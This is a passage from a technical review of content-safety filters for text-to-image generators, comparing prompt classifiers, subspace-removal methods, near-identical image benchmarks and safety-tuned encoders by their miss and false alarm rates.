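HiddenGuard blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold close to zero. Because a sum of linear scores is linear, it is equivalent to one linear classifier on the outputs of all the heads together.

HiddenGuard caught 96.6% of the unsafe test prompts, with a false alarm rate of 0.85% and an AUROC of 0.998. In the same test, Latent Guard caught 50.2% with a false alarm rate of 14.0%. HiddenGuard takes 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. If 1% of prompts were unsafe, about 53% of the prompts HiddenGuard blocked would be unsafe.

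The test was probably much easier than real use. All the benign prompts were COCO captions, and Wang and colleagues had removed every caption that contained a sensitive word. This left few benign prompts that were similar enough to unsafe ones to cause false alarms. Trained on only five benign and five unsafe prompts, HiddenGuard caught 89.7% of the unsafe test prompts, with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. This suggests that the two sets differ in a large and simple way, possibly in writing style as well as in safety.

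Some of the labels are also doubtful, because the test counts every I2P prompt as unsafe, as the test of IGD did. The HiddenGuard paper's examples of hate include a request for a ghost emoji in the style of a chat sticker. HiddenGuard flagged about 95% of I2P prompts, which is a low miss rate by these labels, but a user who wanted the ghost emoji would consider a flag on that prompt a false alarm.

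### The end-of-text vector

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, got good results from the final end-of-text vector alone. Their filter passes the vector's 768 numbers through a three-layer network, which outputs a safety score between 0 and 1, and treats scores of 0.5 or less as unsafe. They trained it on captions of web images and on two collections of adversarial prompts.

SafeGuider was not trained on I2P, where it missed 5.48% of the sexual prompts and 1.40% of the others. It flagged 0.15% of COCO captions and 0.70% of new captions from the same source as its benign training data. On these datasets, then, a single vector from the end of the encoder is enough to separate most unsafe prompts from most benign ones.

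This is consistent with the overlap in HiddenGuard's plot, because classes that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in 768. Stable Diffusion also generates images from the encoder's final vectors, so if a prompt reliably leads to an unsafe image, the information that causes this must be somewhere in those vectors, though not necessarily in the summary.

The studies' t-SNE plots also differ in how clearly they separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The two form clear clusters in SafeGuider's plot of CLIP vectors but are mixed together in Latent Guard's. The choice of benign prompts may explain much of this difference. Latent Guard's safe prompts are rewrites of its unsafe ones, while SafeGuider compares ordinary captions with unsafe prompts from very different sources. Some of those unsafe prompts are strings of unrelated words, which are easy to tell apart from captions whatever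 they mean.

SafeGuider's benign data include prompts with sensitive words, such as one about bridesmaid dresses in nude tones. But Qi and colleagues report false alarms only for whole collections, so a large number of easy captions could hide a high error rate on such prompts.

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for words to remove until the safety score is high enough, while keeping the end-of-text vector similar to the original. The generator then makes an image from the shortened prompt. A false alarm therefore does less harm than in a filter that refuses the request, because the user still gets a picture, although it may lack something they asked for.

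### Neighbors and grades

A filter can handle scattered unsafe prompts by comparing each new prompt with its nearest known examples. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses contrastive training to rearrange CLIP's text features, then stores the vectors of many labeled prompts. For a new prompt, the system finds the closest unsafe and benign examples and measures the prompt's distance to each group. A small classifier then converts the two distances into a safety score.

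Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter blocks every prompt with a similarity above 0.70 to a known unsafe prompt. It would wrongly block a request for a surgical illustration at 0.72 and pass a disguised sexual prompt at 0.68. If the surgical request has a similarity of 0.85 to the nearest stored benign prompts and the disguised prompt only 0.40, a rule that uses both similarities can classify both prompts correctly. The rule doesn't require unsafe prompts to form one cluster, but it needs stored examples near each kind of prompt that users will write.

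For prompts with a low safety score, Disciplined Diffusion generates the image and blurs the regions that seem unsafe. Across four collections of sexual prompts, the method reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected by 96.7% to 99.7%. These figures measure the combined effect of the retrieval and blurring steps, so they don't give the retrieval step's miss rate or false alarm rate.

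The prompt classifier in *InGuard* grades prompts as benign, risky or unsafe. The system modifies the embeddings of risky prompts, which are milder than unsafe ones, so the operator doesn't have to refuse every prompt near the boundary.

The test prompts for InGuard include difficult benign cases, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles the forbidden character Doraemon but is allowed. The prompts come from descriptions of real images, and the researchers never split prompts based on the same image between the training and test sets, so the classifier can't score well by recognizing a scene from training.

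In the whole-system tests, the classifier still flagged many requests that would have produced safe images. Better text features could not remove all of these errors, because only 64.1% of the images that Z-Image-Turbo made from the pornographic prompts were pornographic. A classifier that recognized every such prompt would therefore also flag many requests that lead to safe images.

### Whether unsafe terms share a region

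None of these results shows that unsafe prompts occupy one compact region. Park and colleagues tested this idea because some safety methods depend on it. One of them, SAFREE, collects the embeddings of unsafe terms and finds a subspace that contains much of what they have in common. A subspace is a flat set of points through the origin, such as a line or a plane. SAFREE then removes the part of a prompt's vectors that lies in this subspace.

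If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, removing it from an embedding $e$ gives

$$e' = e - UU^{\top}e$$

For example, removing the horizontal direction from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace is its coverage:

$$\text{Cov}(e; U) = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here it is 9/25, or 0.36. A useful subspace should have high coverage for unsafe terms and low coverage for benign ones.

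The study used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 30 terms for each of the seven categories that Wukong also uses. It compared subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two walls that meet in a corner share a vertical line, so their first principal angle is 0 degrees, and their second is 90 degrees if the corner is square.

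Park and colleagues first checked whether different samples of terms from one category gave the same subspace. They measured the overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which equals 1 for identical subspaces. For unsafe categories, the overlap was only 0.34 with five terms in each sample and 0.56 with ten. A developer who chose a different short list of violent words would therefore remove a noticeably different set of directions.

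Benign categories were also unstable, with overlaps of 0.37 and 0.62 in the same test, so much of the instability probably comes from using few terms in a space with 768 dimensions. The paper also reports an overlap of 0.65 for unsafe samples of 20 terms, but each list has only 30 terms, and two separate samples of that size would need 40.

The researchers then compared the categories with one another. The last column of the table shows the angle whose squared cosine equals each average overlap. The last row shows the value expected for random subspaces of similar size.

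| Subspaces compared | Average overlap | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 | 74° |
| Unsafe categories | 0.028 | 80° |
| Unrelated benign categories | 0.021 | 82° |
| Random directions | About 0.01 | 84° |

Even the dog breeds, which served as the example of a coherent family, didn't overlap much.

This test also compares only the directions in which terms vary within a category, because the researchers subtracted each category's average before computing its subspace. It therefore doesn't measure how close the categories are to each other. Suppose the terms of one unsafe category have the features (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0), those of another have (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1), and benign terms have a first feature near 0. The two unsafe categories vary in perpendicular directions, so their overlap is zero, but a filter that blocks everything with a first feature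 above 2.5 would still catch both.

A third experiment tested whether a subspace from six categories covers the seventh. For a held-out category $c$, the transfer ratio is

$$\text{HTR}(c) = \frac{\text{average coverage of terms in } c}{\text{average coverage of terms in the other six}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the subspace covers the new category as well as the old ones. The ratios were far below 1, and adding more directions didn't close the gap. Some gap is expected, because the subspace was built from the terms of the six old categories, and the paper mentions no separate test terms for them. Still, a developer can't assume that a subspace built from known kinds of unsafe content will cover a new kind.

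### Coverage and selectivity

A developer might try to solve this problem by removing more directions. How many are necessary depends on how widely the unsafe terms spread, which the study measures with the effective rank. Let $p_j$ be the share of the total variation that lies along the $j$-th main direction. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

If two directions each account for half of the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, it is about 1.4.

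The length of the lists limits the values reported earlier (about 22 for one category and 187 for all seven), because 30 terms can vary in at most 29 directions and 210 terms in at most 209. Longer lists would probably give higher values.

The two figures don't quite fit the stated formula. Seven categories with an effective rank of 22 can contribute at most 154 to the pooled value, and differences between their averages can add at most 6. The pooled value should therefore be at most about 160, so the researchers may have used different versions of the formula. But even 160 is far more directions than a compact subspace would have.

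Removing many directions is harmless only if benign terms don't use them. This is why Park and colleagues trained the linear classifier described earlier. It flagged 27.0% of benign terms near the boundary, compared with 3.4% of general benign terms. The near-boundary terms came from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. If a tenth of a service's benign requests were near the boundary and the same rates applied, the overall false alarm rate would be 5.8%, and that tenth would cause almost half of the false alarms.

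The classifier also caught nearly all of the held-out unsafe terms, so unsafe terms share something that distinguishes them from ordinary benign terms, even though their categories vary in different directions. The false alarms show that some benign terms share it too. The 27.0% may be too low for the hardest cases, since the near-boundary lists include easy terms such as "museum" and "camera crew". But "bleeding" appears in both the unsafe list for self-harm and the benign list for medical emergencies, so a filter that reads only that word can't be right for both.

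Projection had a similar effect on benign terms. After removing an unsafe subspace, the researchers measured how similar each term's vector remained to the original and how many of its ten nearest words it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, followed by near-boundary terms and then general benign terms. This order was the same with two other text encoders, T5 and a larger version of CLIP. Removing a larger subspace did more damage to benign terms.

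The study calls this a trade-off between coverage and selectivity. Removing a small subspace misses many kinds of unsafe content, while removing a large one changes the meaning of benign prompts. Suppose one direction represents violence, another nudity and a third sport, and "boxing" has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing only the nudity direction leaves "boxing" intact but doesn't affect violent prompts. Removing both unsafe directions also covers violence, but it leaves only the sport component of "boxing", whose cosine similarity to the original vector is 0.8.

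The trade-off affects some filters more than others. A trained classifier can use benign examples to choose its boundary, while a subspace built only from unsafe terms includes no information about benign prompts. Latent Guard and Disciplined Diffusion can also flag separate groups of unsafe prompts without flagging everything between them. They still have trouble separating benign and unsafe prompts that have nearly the same features.

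### Corrections based on matched pairs

Park and colleagues propose a method called CALM, which changes the generation process instead of blocking the prompt. It uses 30 pairs of terms for each category, each with an unsafe term and a related benign one, such as "shooting" and "photography" or "beating" and "drumming". For a prompt with summary vector $x$ and a pair with unsafe vector $u_i$ and benign vector $b_i$, CALM computes the margin

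$$m_i = \cos(x, u_i) - \cos(x, b_i)$$

A request for a fashion shoot might have a similarity of 0.58 to "shooting" and 0.70 to "photography", which gives a margin of −0.12. A request for a gunfight might have similarities of 0.62 and 0.55, which gives a margin of 0.07. CALM combines the margins within each category, giving the largest the most weight. It then selects up to three categories with positive scores, or leaves the prompt unchanged if no category has a positive score.

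For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe and benign vectors to get a direction $q$ of length 1. It corrects the vector $h$ of a word only if the word lies too far toward the unsafe side. When one category applies, the correction is

$$h' = h - (q \cdot h + 0.05\lVert h \rVert)\,q$$

If $h$ has length 1 and $q \cdot h$ is 0.2, the word moves by 0.25, just across the boundary to the benign side. This is the smallest change that satisfies the rule. CALM also applies a related correction to the predicted noise during the first 30% of the denoising steps, in case unsafe content remains.

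On a sample of 379 I2P prompts, CALM reduced the average rate of unsafe content across the seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%, as measured with a vision-language model. In a smaller test with prompts from attack collections, NudeNet detected nudity in 6.7% of cases with CALM and 45.6% with a single subspace for all categories. CALM followed ordinary COCO captions almost as closely as the original generator did. For near-boundary prompts, the paper shows example images but does not measure how often the correction removed something the user was allowed to request.

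These experiments used text features, and Park and colleagues suggest studying the generator's internal features in future work. Images could separate better or worse than the words that describe them. "Bleeding" has the same embedding whether a user means first aid or self-harm, but an image encoder might distinguish a nurse with a bandage from a person with a blade. Conversely, the prompts "a stunt actor in a staged fight" and "a man beaten in the street" clearly differ in wording, but a generator could draw almost the same picture for both.

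## Near-identical images with opposite labels

A small change to an image, such as removing a weapon, can reverse its label. The original and edited images form a minimal pair, which can be used to test whether a filter recognizes the detail that determines the label.

### Editing the unsafe detail

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,510 image pairs. The unsafe images came from the LlavaGuard dataset, which includes written policies and an explanation of why each image violates them. A language model turned each explanation into a short editing instruction, and an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, applied it. The researchers edited images only from unsafe to safe, because most unsafe images have a single feature that makes them unsafe, whereas a benign image can become unsafe in many ways.

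GPT-4o then checked each edit by answering about five yes-or-no questions. Some were about the detail that should have changed, and others were about things that should have stayed the same, such as a flag in the background. None were about whether the image was safe, because the benchmark was meant to test that judgment. About 72% of the edits failed this check, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand.

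They then gave eight vision-language models an image and the relevant policy, and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The table shows five of the models. The miss and false alarm rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall because both test sets are balanced.

| Model | Accuracy, LlavaGuard / pairs | Miss rate, LlavaGuard / pairs | False alarm rate, LlavaGuard / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
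| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3% / 73.0% | 30% / 36% | 19% / 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 72.9% / 69.9% | 33% / 38% | 22% / 22% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% / 63.1% | 54% / 61% | 10% / 13% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.3% / 67.1% | 49% / 56% | 17% / 9% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5% / 57.9% | 68% / 79% | 7% / 5% |

All eight models were less accurate on the pairs than on the ordinary LlavaGuard images, by 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points and 3.3 on average. No model exceeded 76% on either set.

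The lower accuracy comes mostly from missed unsafe images. Models probably missed more of them because of how the images were selected, since an unsafe detail that an editor can remove cleanly may also be easy for a model to overlook. The editing can't be the cause, because the unsafe half of each pair is an original LlavaGuard image. The false alarm rate, which depends on the edited images, rose noticeably only for GPT-4o and fell or hardly changed for the other seven models. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models confuse a benign image with its unsafe counterpart.

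The most common error was calling both images in a pair safe. GPT-4o did this in at least 48% of pairs, because it missed 61% of the unsafe images and flagged only 13% of the benign ones. But a filter that rarely flags anything will often make this error, however good its features are. Helbling and colleagues also compared four open models across all thresholds, and the models ranked the paired images less accurately than they ranked ordinary LlavaGuard images. A better threshold would therefore not have removed this difference in accuracy, although the selection of unsafe images also affects the comparison.

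### Similar features that a filter can still separate

Helbling and colleagues examined the features themselves using the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA 1.5. The two images in a pair were much closer in cosine similarity than ordinary LlavaGuard images were to their closest match with the opposite label. LLaVA 1.5 also misjudged more similar pairs more often, which suggests that some of its errors start in the encoder. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis with other models, and LLaVA 1.5 was the model whose accuracy differed least between the two test sets.

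High similarity between a benign image and an unsafe one doesn't necessarily mean that the classes overlap. Suppose a benign image has the features (10, 0) and a near-identical unsafe image has (10, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.995, but a filter that blocks every image with a second feature above 0.5 separates them. The filter makes mistakes only if the second feature also varies for unrelated reasons, for example if it ranges from −3 to 3 among benign images.

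An experiment with training data suggests that encoders do keep some of the relevant differences. Suppose the features of an unsafe image are the sum of a background $b$ and a harmful detail $h$, while those of a benign image are only a background. A simple linear classifier can use the difference between the class averages as its weights:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{x}_{\text{benign}} = h + \big(\bar{b}_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{b}_{\text{benign}}\big)$$

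The term in brackets varies by chance with the images the developer collects. If backgrounds vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and there are $n$ images per class, the term has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. This equals $\sigma$ for two images per class and $\sigma/4$ for 32. If every benign image is an edited copy of an unsafe one, the backgrounds cancel and only $h$ remains.

Helbling and colleagues trained linear probes on 2 to 32 images per class, using features from CLIP and three other encoders. Adding edited copies of the unsafe images improved F1 and AUROC on new LlavaGuard images. If the editing had left the features unchanged, the probes would have received identical vectors with opposite labels, which would have made training harder. Some of the improvement may come from having more training images.

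The test images were ordinary LlavaGuard images, so the results don't give a probe's error rate on near-identical pairs. But a probe tested on the pairs could score well by detecting traces of editing, because every benign image in them has been edited.

### Why the features overlap

An encoder may discard the small detail that distinguishes two near-identical images, but this probably doesn't explain every error. GPT-4o rejected most of the failed edits when asked specific questions, yet it missed 61% of the unsafe images when asked to apply a policy. It could apparently recognize many details when a question named them, so some of its misses probably come from how it applied the policy.

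Other images are harmful because of how their objects are related, even though each object is harmless on its own. For example, one picture might show a child at a table where an adult drinks wine, and another might show the child drinking the wine. Both contain a child, an adult, a table and a glass. If an encoder represented an image as the sum of one vector per object, the two pictures would have the same features, and no classifier could separate them. Real encoders keep some information about how objects are arranged, but a filter that responds mainly to which objects are present will make similar errors.

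A scene graph describes such relations by listing the objects in an image and connecting them with labels such as "holds" or "drinks". The first picture's graph would contain the link "adult drinks wine" and the second's "child drinks wine", so a classifier that reads the graph can distinguish them. Researchers presented a scene-graph detector for unsafe images at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The approach still depends on a network to extract the correct links, and its errors carry over to the classifier.

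People may also disagree about the label, and then better features don't help. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for UnsafeBench's annotators gives an idea of the scale of the problem. Kappa compares the actual rate of agreement $A$ with the rate $A_c$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

If annotators choose only between "safe" and "unsafe" and use each label half the time, $A_c$ is 0.5. A kappa of 0.47 then means that two annotators agree on 73.5% of images. Even the best possible filter would contradict a randomly chosen annotator on between 16% and 27% of images. The rate would be 16% if every image were equally contentious, and 27% if annotators agreed completely on some images and split evenly on the rest.

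Automatic classifiers disagree as well. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on 7.94 million generated images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the images, ShieldGemma 2 1.7%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.4% and Llama Guard 3 12.8%. About 16% of the images were flagged by at least one classifier, compared with 6% of 1.5 million real photographs. Much of this disagreement probably reflects different policies. A detailed written policy can settle some of these cases, but not those in which reviewers accept the policy and still interpret the picture differently.

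### Unsafe images from safe training data

If unsafe images mostly combine things that also appear in benign images, a filter has to recognize the combination. Friedrich and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they do. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on image sets that differed in how many images LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe. Each trained model then generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard judged those images too.

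| Training images | Generated images judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% flagged by LlavaGuard | 26.4% |
| 1.2% flagged by LlavaGuard, as in the original collection | 20.6% |
| None flagged by LlavaGuard | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of the four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real photographs, none flagged by LlavaGuard | 23.1% |

For the 1,000 safe prompts, LlavaGuard flagged about 1% of the images, whichever data the image model was trained on. Ordinary users would therefore have noticed little difference between the models.

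Friedrich and colleagues infer that the generator can compose unsafe content from individually safe images. They argue that mislabeled training images are too rare to explain the results. Only 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard had accepted were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers, and removing every image that any classifier flagged still left a rate of 13.6%. Some unsafe images that all four classifiers missed may remain, but they would need a very large effect to explain that rate.

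A more serious alternative explanation is that LlavaGuard misjudged some of the generated images. After 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps, it flagged 33.5% of the images from the model with no flagged training images in one run and 28.8% in another. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to about 15.6% in both. A partly trained generator is unlikely to be better at composing unsafe scenes than a fully trained one, so LlavaGuard probably mistook some malformed pictures for unsafe ones. The paper describes a case in which excessive fine-tuning damaged a model and produced artifacts that triggered LlavaGuard. Some of the flagged images from the fully trained models may be false alarms too. The four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the images from the model without flagged training images.

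The text encoder also contributes. Its developers trained it separately, so it can represent unsafe subjects even if the generator's training images contain none. With an ordinary CLIP text encoder, 14.7% of the filtered model's images were unsafe, compared with 9.6% with Safe-CLIP, a version trained to treat unsafe inputs like safe ones. However, removing an "unsafe" direction from the ordinary encoder's output didn't reduce the rate, so the information about unsafe subjects doesn't seem to lie along a single direction.

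None of these experiments identifies the parts that were combined to make an unsafe image. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, use harmless images to show that a generator can combine parts in this way. They trained a small generator on images of handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in both thick and thin strokes but 0 to 4 only in thin strokes. The model could still draw a thick 4, because it had learned thickness and digit identity separately.

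In the same study, the researchers took CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, and excluded every image that contained a concept from any of 11 restricted categories, such as weapons. This removed about 38% of the collection. A generator trained on the remaining images produced a requested restricted concept in 0.11% of cases, compared with 29.06% for one trained on the full collection. When Friedrich and colleagues removed only the 1.2% of images that LlavaGuard judged unsafe as a whole, the unsafe rate fell from 20.6% to 16.6%.

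The comparison is rough because the two studies used different generators, prompts and judges. Still, it fits the idea that a generator needs examples of a distinctive object, such as a rifle, to depict it, but can compose an unsafe situation from people and objects in benign pictures. The results by category in *No Safe Dose* also fit this idea. As the share of flagged training images rose from 0% to 9.6%, the share of generated images with unsafe nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the amount of unsafe training data.

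Image generators therefore seem to produce unsafe content partly by learning from unsafe examples and partly by combining ordinary parts. A filter can still work on these combinations, because they can still have distinctive features. Friedrich and colleagues counted an image as unsafe only if a classifier flagged it, so their results don't measure how many unsafe images classifiers miss.

### Training an encoder to separate them

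Developers can also retrain the encoder to move benign and unsafe images apart. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues did this with a version of CLIP called HySAC. Its features lie in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the center. This suits hierarchies, because a general category near the center can branch into many specific ones farther out.

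HySAC treats unsafe content as a more specific version of safe content. The training data, called ViSU, contain 165,000 groups of four items: a benign image, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. Training arranges them by distance from the center, with the benign caption closest, followed by the benign image, the unsafe caption and the unsafe image. It also places each item inside a cone that starts at the one before it. For an item $q$, the angle between the axis and the edge of the cone is

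$$\omega(q) = \arcsin\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert \tilde{q} \rVert}\right)$$

Here $K$ is 0.1, $\kappa$ describes how strongly the space curves, and $\lVert \tilde{q} \rVert$ increases with the item's distance from the center. If $\kappa$ is 1, the cone's angle $\omega(q)$ is 30 degrees at a length of 0.4 and about 14.5 degrees at 0.8, so more specific items have narrower cones. If the next item's angle $\phi$ exceeds $\omega(q)$, the item lies outside the cone and training applies a penalty of $\phi - \omega(q)$.

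The arrangement improved searches meant to lead from unsafe to safe content. Given an unsafe caption, HySAC ranked the matching benign image first in 30.5% of cases, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP and 2.0% for CLIP. A version of HySAC in ordinary flat space did so in only 2.1% of cases, so the curved space mattered for this training method.

HySAC can also serve as a filter that blocks any image beyond a certain distance from the center. Poppi and colleagues tested this on a collection of nude images and on a mixed set of 237 benign and 205 unsafe images:

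| Distance threshold | Miss rate, nude images | Miss rate, mixed set | False alarm rate, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.53 | 10.8% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.54 | 40.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

The paper's main comparison of filters gives a miss rate of 0.5% for nude images and a false alarm rate of 16.5% for the mixed set, but at different thresholds, and no threshold in the table achieves both. Changing the threshold by 0.01 also has a large effect, so an operator would have to choose it carefully.

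LAION's classifier, which uses ordinary CLIP features, missed 11.0% of the unsafe images in the mixed set and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the benign ones. By these figures, it separated the two classes better than HySAC. The paper gives HySAC a slightly higher accuracy, 78.9% against 76.9%, but neither value matches the published error rates, which imply about 88% for HySAC and 95% for LAION's classifier. The test was fairly easy because none of the benign images contained people.

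The training data have another weakness for a filter that checks generated images. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) explains that ViSU's benign examples come from COCO, a dataset of photographs, while an image generator produced the unsafe images. HySAC could therefore learn to place generated images farther from the center whatever they show. It must have learned more than that, because it recognized many real unsafe images, but a service whose images are all generated would need a separate test. Many of the ViSU pairs also match poorly. For example, ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake next to fruit.

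The hierarchy's assumption that unsafe images are more specific than safe ones may not always hold either. An added detail can make an image acceptable, as when a picture of a wound also shows a nurse treating it, and the safe image is then the more specific one. HySAC's features also don't work in Stable Diffusion unless developers adapt the generator to them.

### Moving unsafe content into the safe region

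SafeR-CLIP does nearly the opposite of HySAC, because it moves unsafe inputs toward benign ones. It builds on Safe-CLIP, which had to move each unsafe example toward a fixed counterpart, even when the two had little in common. SafeR-CLIP instead searches the training captions for the benign caption most similar to the unsafe one. Let $v$ be the new features of an unsafe image, $t_u$ the original features of its unsafe caption, and $t_b$ those of the closest benign caption. Part of the training loss is

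$$L = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big[\cos(v, t_u) - \cos(v, t_b)\big]\Big)$$

The loss falls from 0.74 to 0.60 if training changes the similarities from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.10 and 0.30. Shorter movements do less damage to the rest of the encoder. Across 11 standard collections, the original CLIP classified 74.3% of images correctly without specific training, compared with 52.2% for Safe-CLIP and 60.2% for SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP recovered about a third of the accuracy that Safe-CLIP had lost.

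Yousaf and colleagues also used SafeR-CLIP's text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On I2P prompts, the average rate of unsafe images fell from 37.1% to 16.0%, almost the same as with Safe-CLIP. But the training that reduces unsafe images also makes the encoder less suitable for a filter. If the training succeeded completely, an unsafe image would have the same features as a benign one, and no classifier using those features could tell them apart. An operator who uses SafeR-CLIP in the generator should therefore use a different encoder in the filter.

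Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, move unsafe prompts much farther. Their method, called Distorting Embedding Space (DES), finds the benign prompt whose vector $s$ is least similar to that of each unsafe prompt. It then subtracts the direction of the word "nudity", $n$, to obtain a target:

$$t = s - \lambda\,\frac{n}{\lVert n \rVert}$$

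The number $\lambda$ controls how much to subtract. Training moves the unsafe prompt's vector toward $t$ and is meant to leave the vectors of benign prompts where they were. It also moves the vector for "nudity" toward that of an empty prompt, so that the word loses its effect on the generator.

The training takes 90 seconds and adds no computation when the generator runs. Across four collections of adversarial prompts, the average share that produced nudity fell from 78.0% to 0.5% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 56.4% to 8.9% in FLUX.1, a newer generator with more than one text encoder. Images from ordinary captions matched their prompts slightly less well, with the CLIP score falling from 26.5 to 25.5.

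Ahn and Jung subtract the "nudity" direction because even the selected benign prompts had a positive similarity to that word. That similarity may come from a large component that the vectors share and that has nothing to do with nudity, like the 10 in the earlier example. A trained classifier can ignore such a component, so the positive similarity alone doesn't show that benign and unsafe prompts overlap.

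The method gives less protection to benign prompts that are more similar to "nudity", so they can move along with the unsafe ones. This could affect requests for classical sculpture or medical illustrations. The published measure of image quality uses general COCO captions, so it would detect little of any damage to prompts near the boundary, like those collected for CALM.

### A removable part of the generator

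Pristine Models separate unsafe content inside the generator. Sundara Rajan and colleagues divide each attention layer into branches with their own parameters. For an unsafe training image, a language model splits the caption into an unsafe concept and everything else. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" for the unsafe branch and "A dark object resting on sand" for a shared branch. The layer adds both results to the image features $x$:

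$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Benign images also train the shared branch, so it can learn about sand, light and shadows from all the data. After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch.

An experiment with ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, tested whether the unsafe knowledge ends up in that branch. The researchers treated 131 classes related to dogs as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. Without the unsafe branch, a classifier almost never recognized a requested unsafe object in the generated images. With the branch, it recognized the object in 42% of images from one version of the generator and 62% from another. But the separation wasn't complete, because when prompts described an unsafe object without naming it, the second version still produced it 6.2% of the time without the branch, compared with 40.2% for an ordinary generator.

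On CC12M, the method kept some of the benefit of training on restricted images:

| Generator | Restricted concept produced when requested | DPG-Bench score | PRISM-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all images | 29.06% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Pristine, without the unsafe branch | 1.63% | 82.31 | 5.02 |
| Trained only on unrestricted images | 0.11% | 79.30 | 4.79 |

DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure the quality of images from safe prompts. On DPG-Bench, Pristine recovered about 61% of the quality lost through filtering, but it recovered only 29% on PRISM-Bench. It also produced restricted concepts about 15 times as often as the generator that had never been trained on them.

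Developers have to choose the forbidden concepts and label the whole collection before training, so they need another method if the policy changes later. Most of the concepts in these experiments were harmless stand-ins, such as garbage trucks, or distinct subjects, such as weapons and cartoon characters. A caption about a rifle on sand is easy to split into an unsafe object and a benign setting. This is harder when the caption describes one person humiliating another, because the people and the setting are all ordinary. Sundara Rajan and colleagues did not test a category like this.

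## When the images differ from the filter's training data

A filter's boundary fits the images that its developers used to train and test it. If a new generator or visual style changes the features of benign or unsafe images, the same boundary can produce many more errors. The two classes may still be separable, but by a different boundary.

### A misplaced boundary and lost separation

In the earlier example, the filter's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for benign images and 3.29 for unsafe ones. At a threshold of 1.645, the filter misses 5% of unsafe images and blocks 5% of benign ones. Suppose a new generator produces images that all score 1.645 lower. The filter now misses half of the unsafe images. But the two means are as far apart as before, so the threshold is only misplaced, and lowering it to 0 brings both error rates back to 5%.

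If only the unsafe images score lower, the filter again misses half of them, but the means are now only 1.645 apart. Even the best threshold, about 0.82, leaves both error rates at 21%. The operator would need other features to recover the lost separation.

| Change in scores | Miss rate, old threshold | False alarm rate, old threshold | TV | Both error rates, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
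| None | 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 5% |
| All images score lower | 50% | 0.05% | 0.90 | 5% |
| Only unsafe images score lower | 50% | 5% | 0.59 | 21% |

An operator who tracks only the share of blocked images could overlook the loss of separation. If 1% of images are unsafe, the filter originally blocks 5.9% of all images. That share falls to about 0.5% when all scores drop, but only to 5.5% when only the unsafe images' scores drop.

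The same distinction applies to a linear filter with many features. If $w$ contains the filter's weights and every feature vector $x$ moves by the same amount $d$, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + d) = w \cdot x + w \cdot d$$

If the features of all images shift by the same vector $d$, every score from a linear filter with weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot d$, so moving the threshold by the same amount compensates exactly. If $d$ is perpendicular to $w$, the scores don't change at all, however different the new images look. But if benign and unsafe images shift differently, the filter may need new weights. Changing the weights won't help if the features no longer capture the difference between benign and unsafe images.

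*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes a misplaced boundary in the related task of telling generated images from real ones. One popular detector, CNNSpot, was trained on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, and tends to classify fakes from other generators, such as Midjourney, as real. Correcting the detector's scores restored accuracy without retraining.

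### Web images and generated images in UnsafeBench

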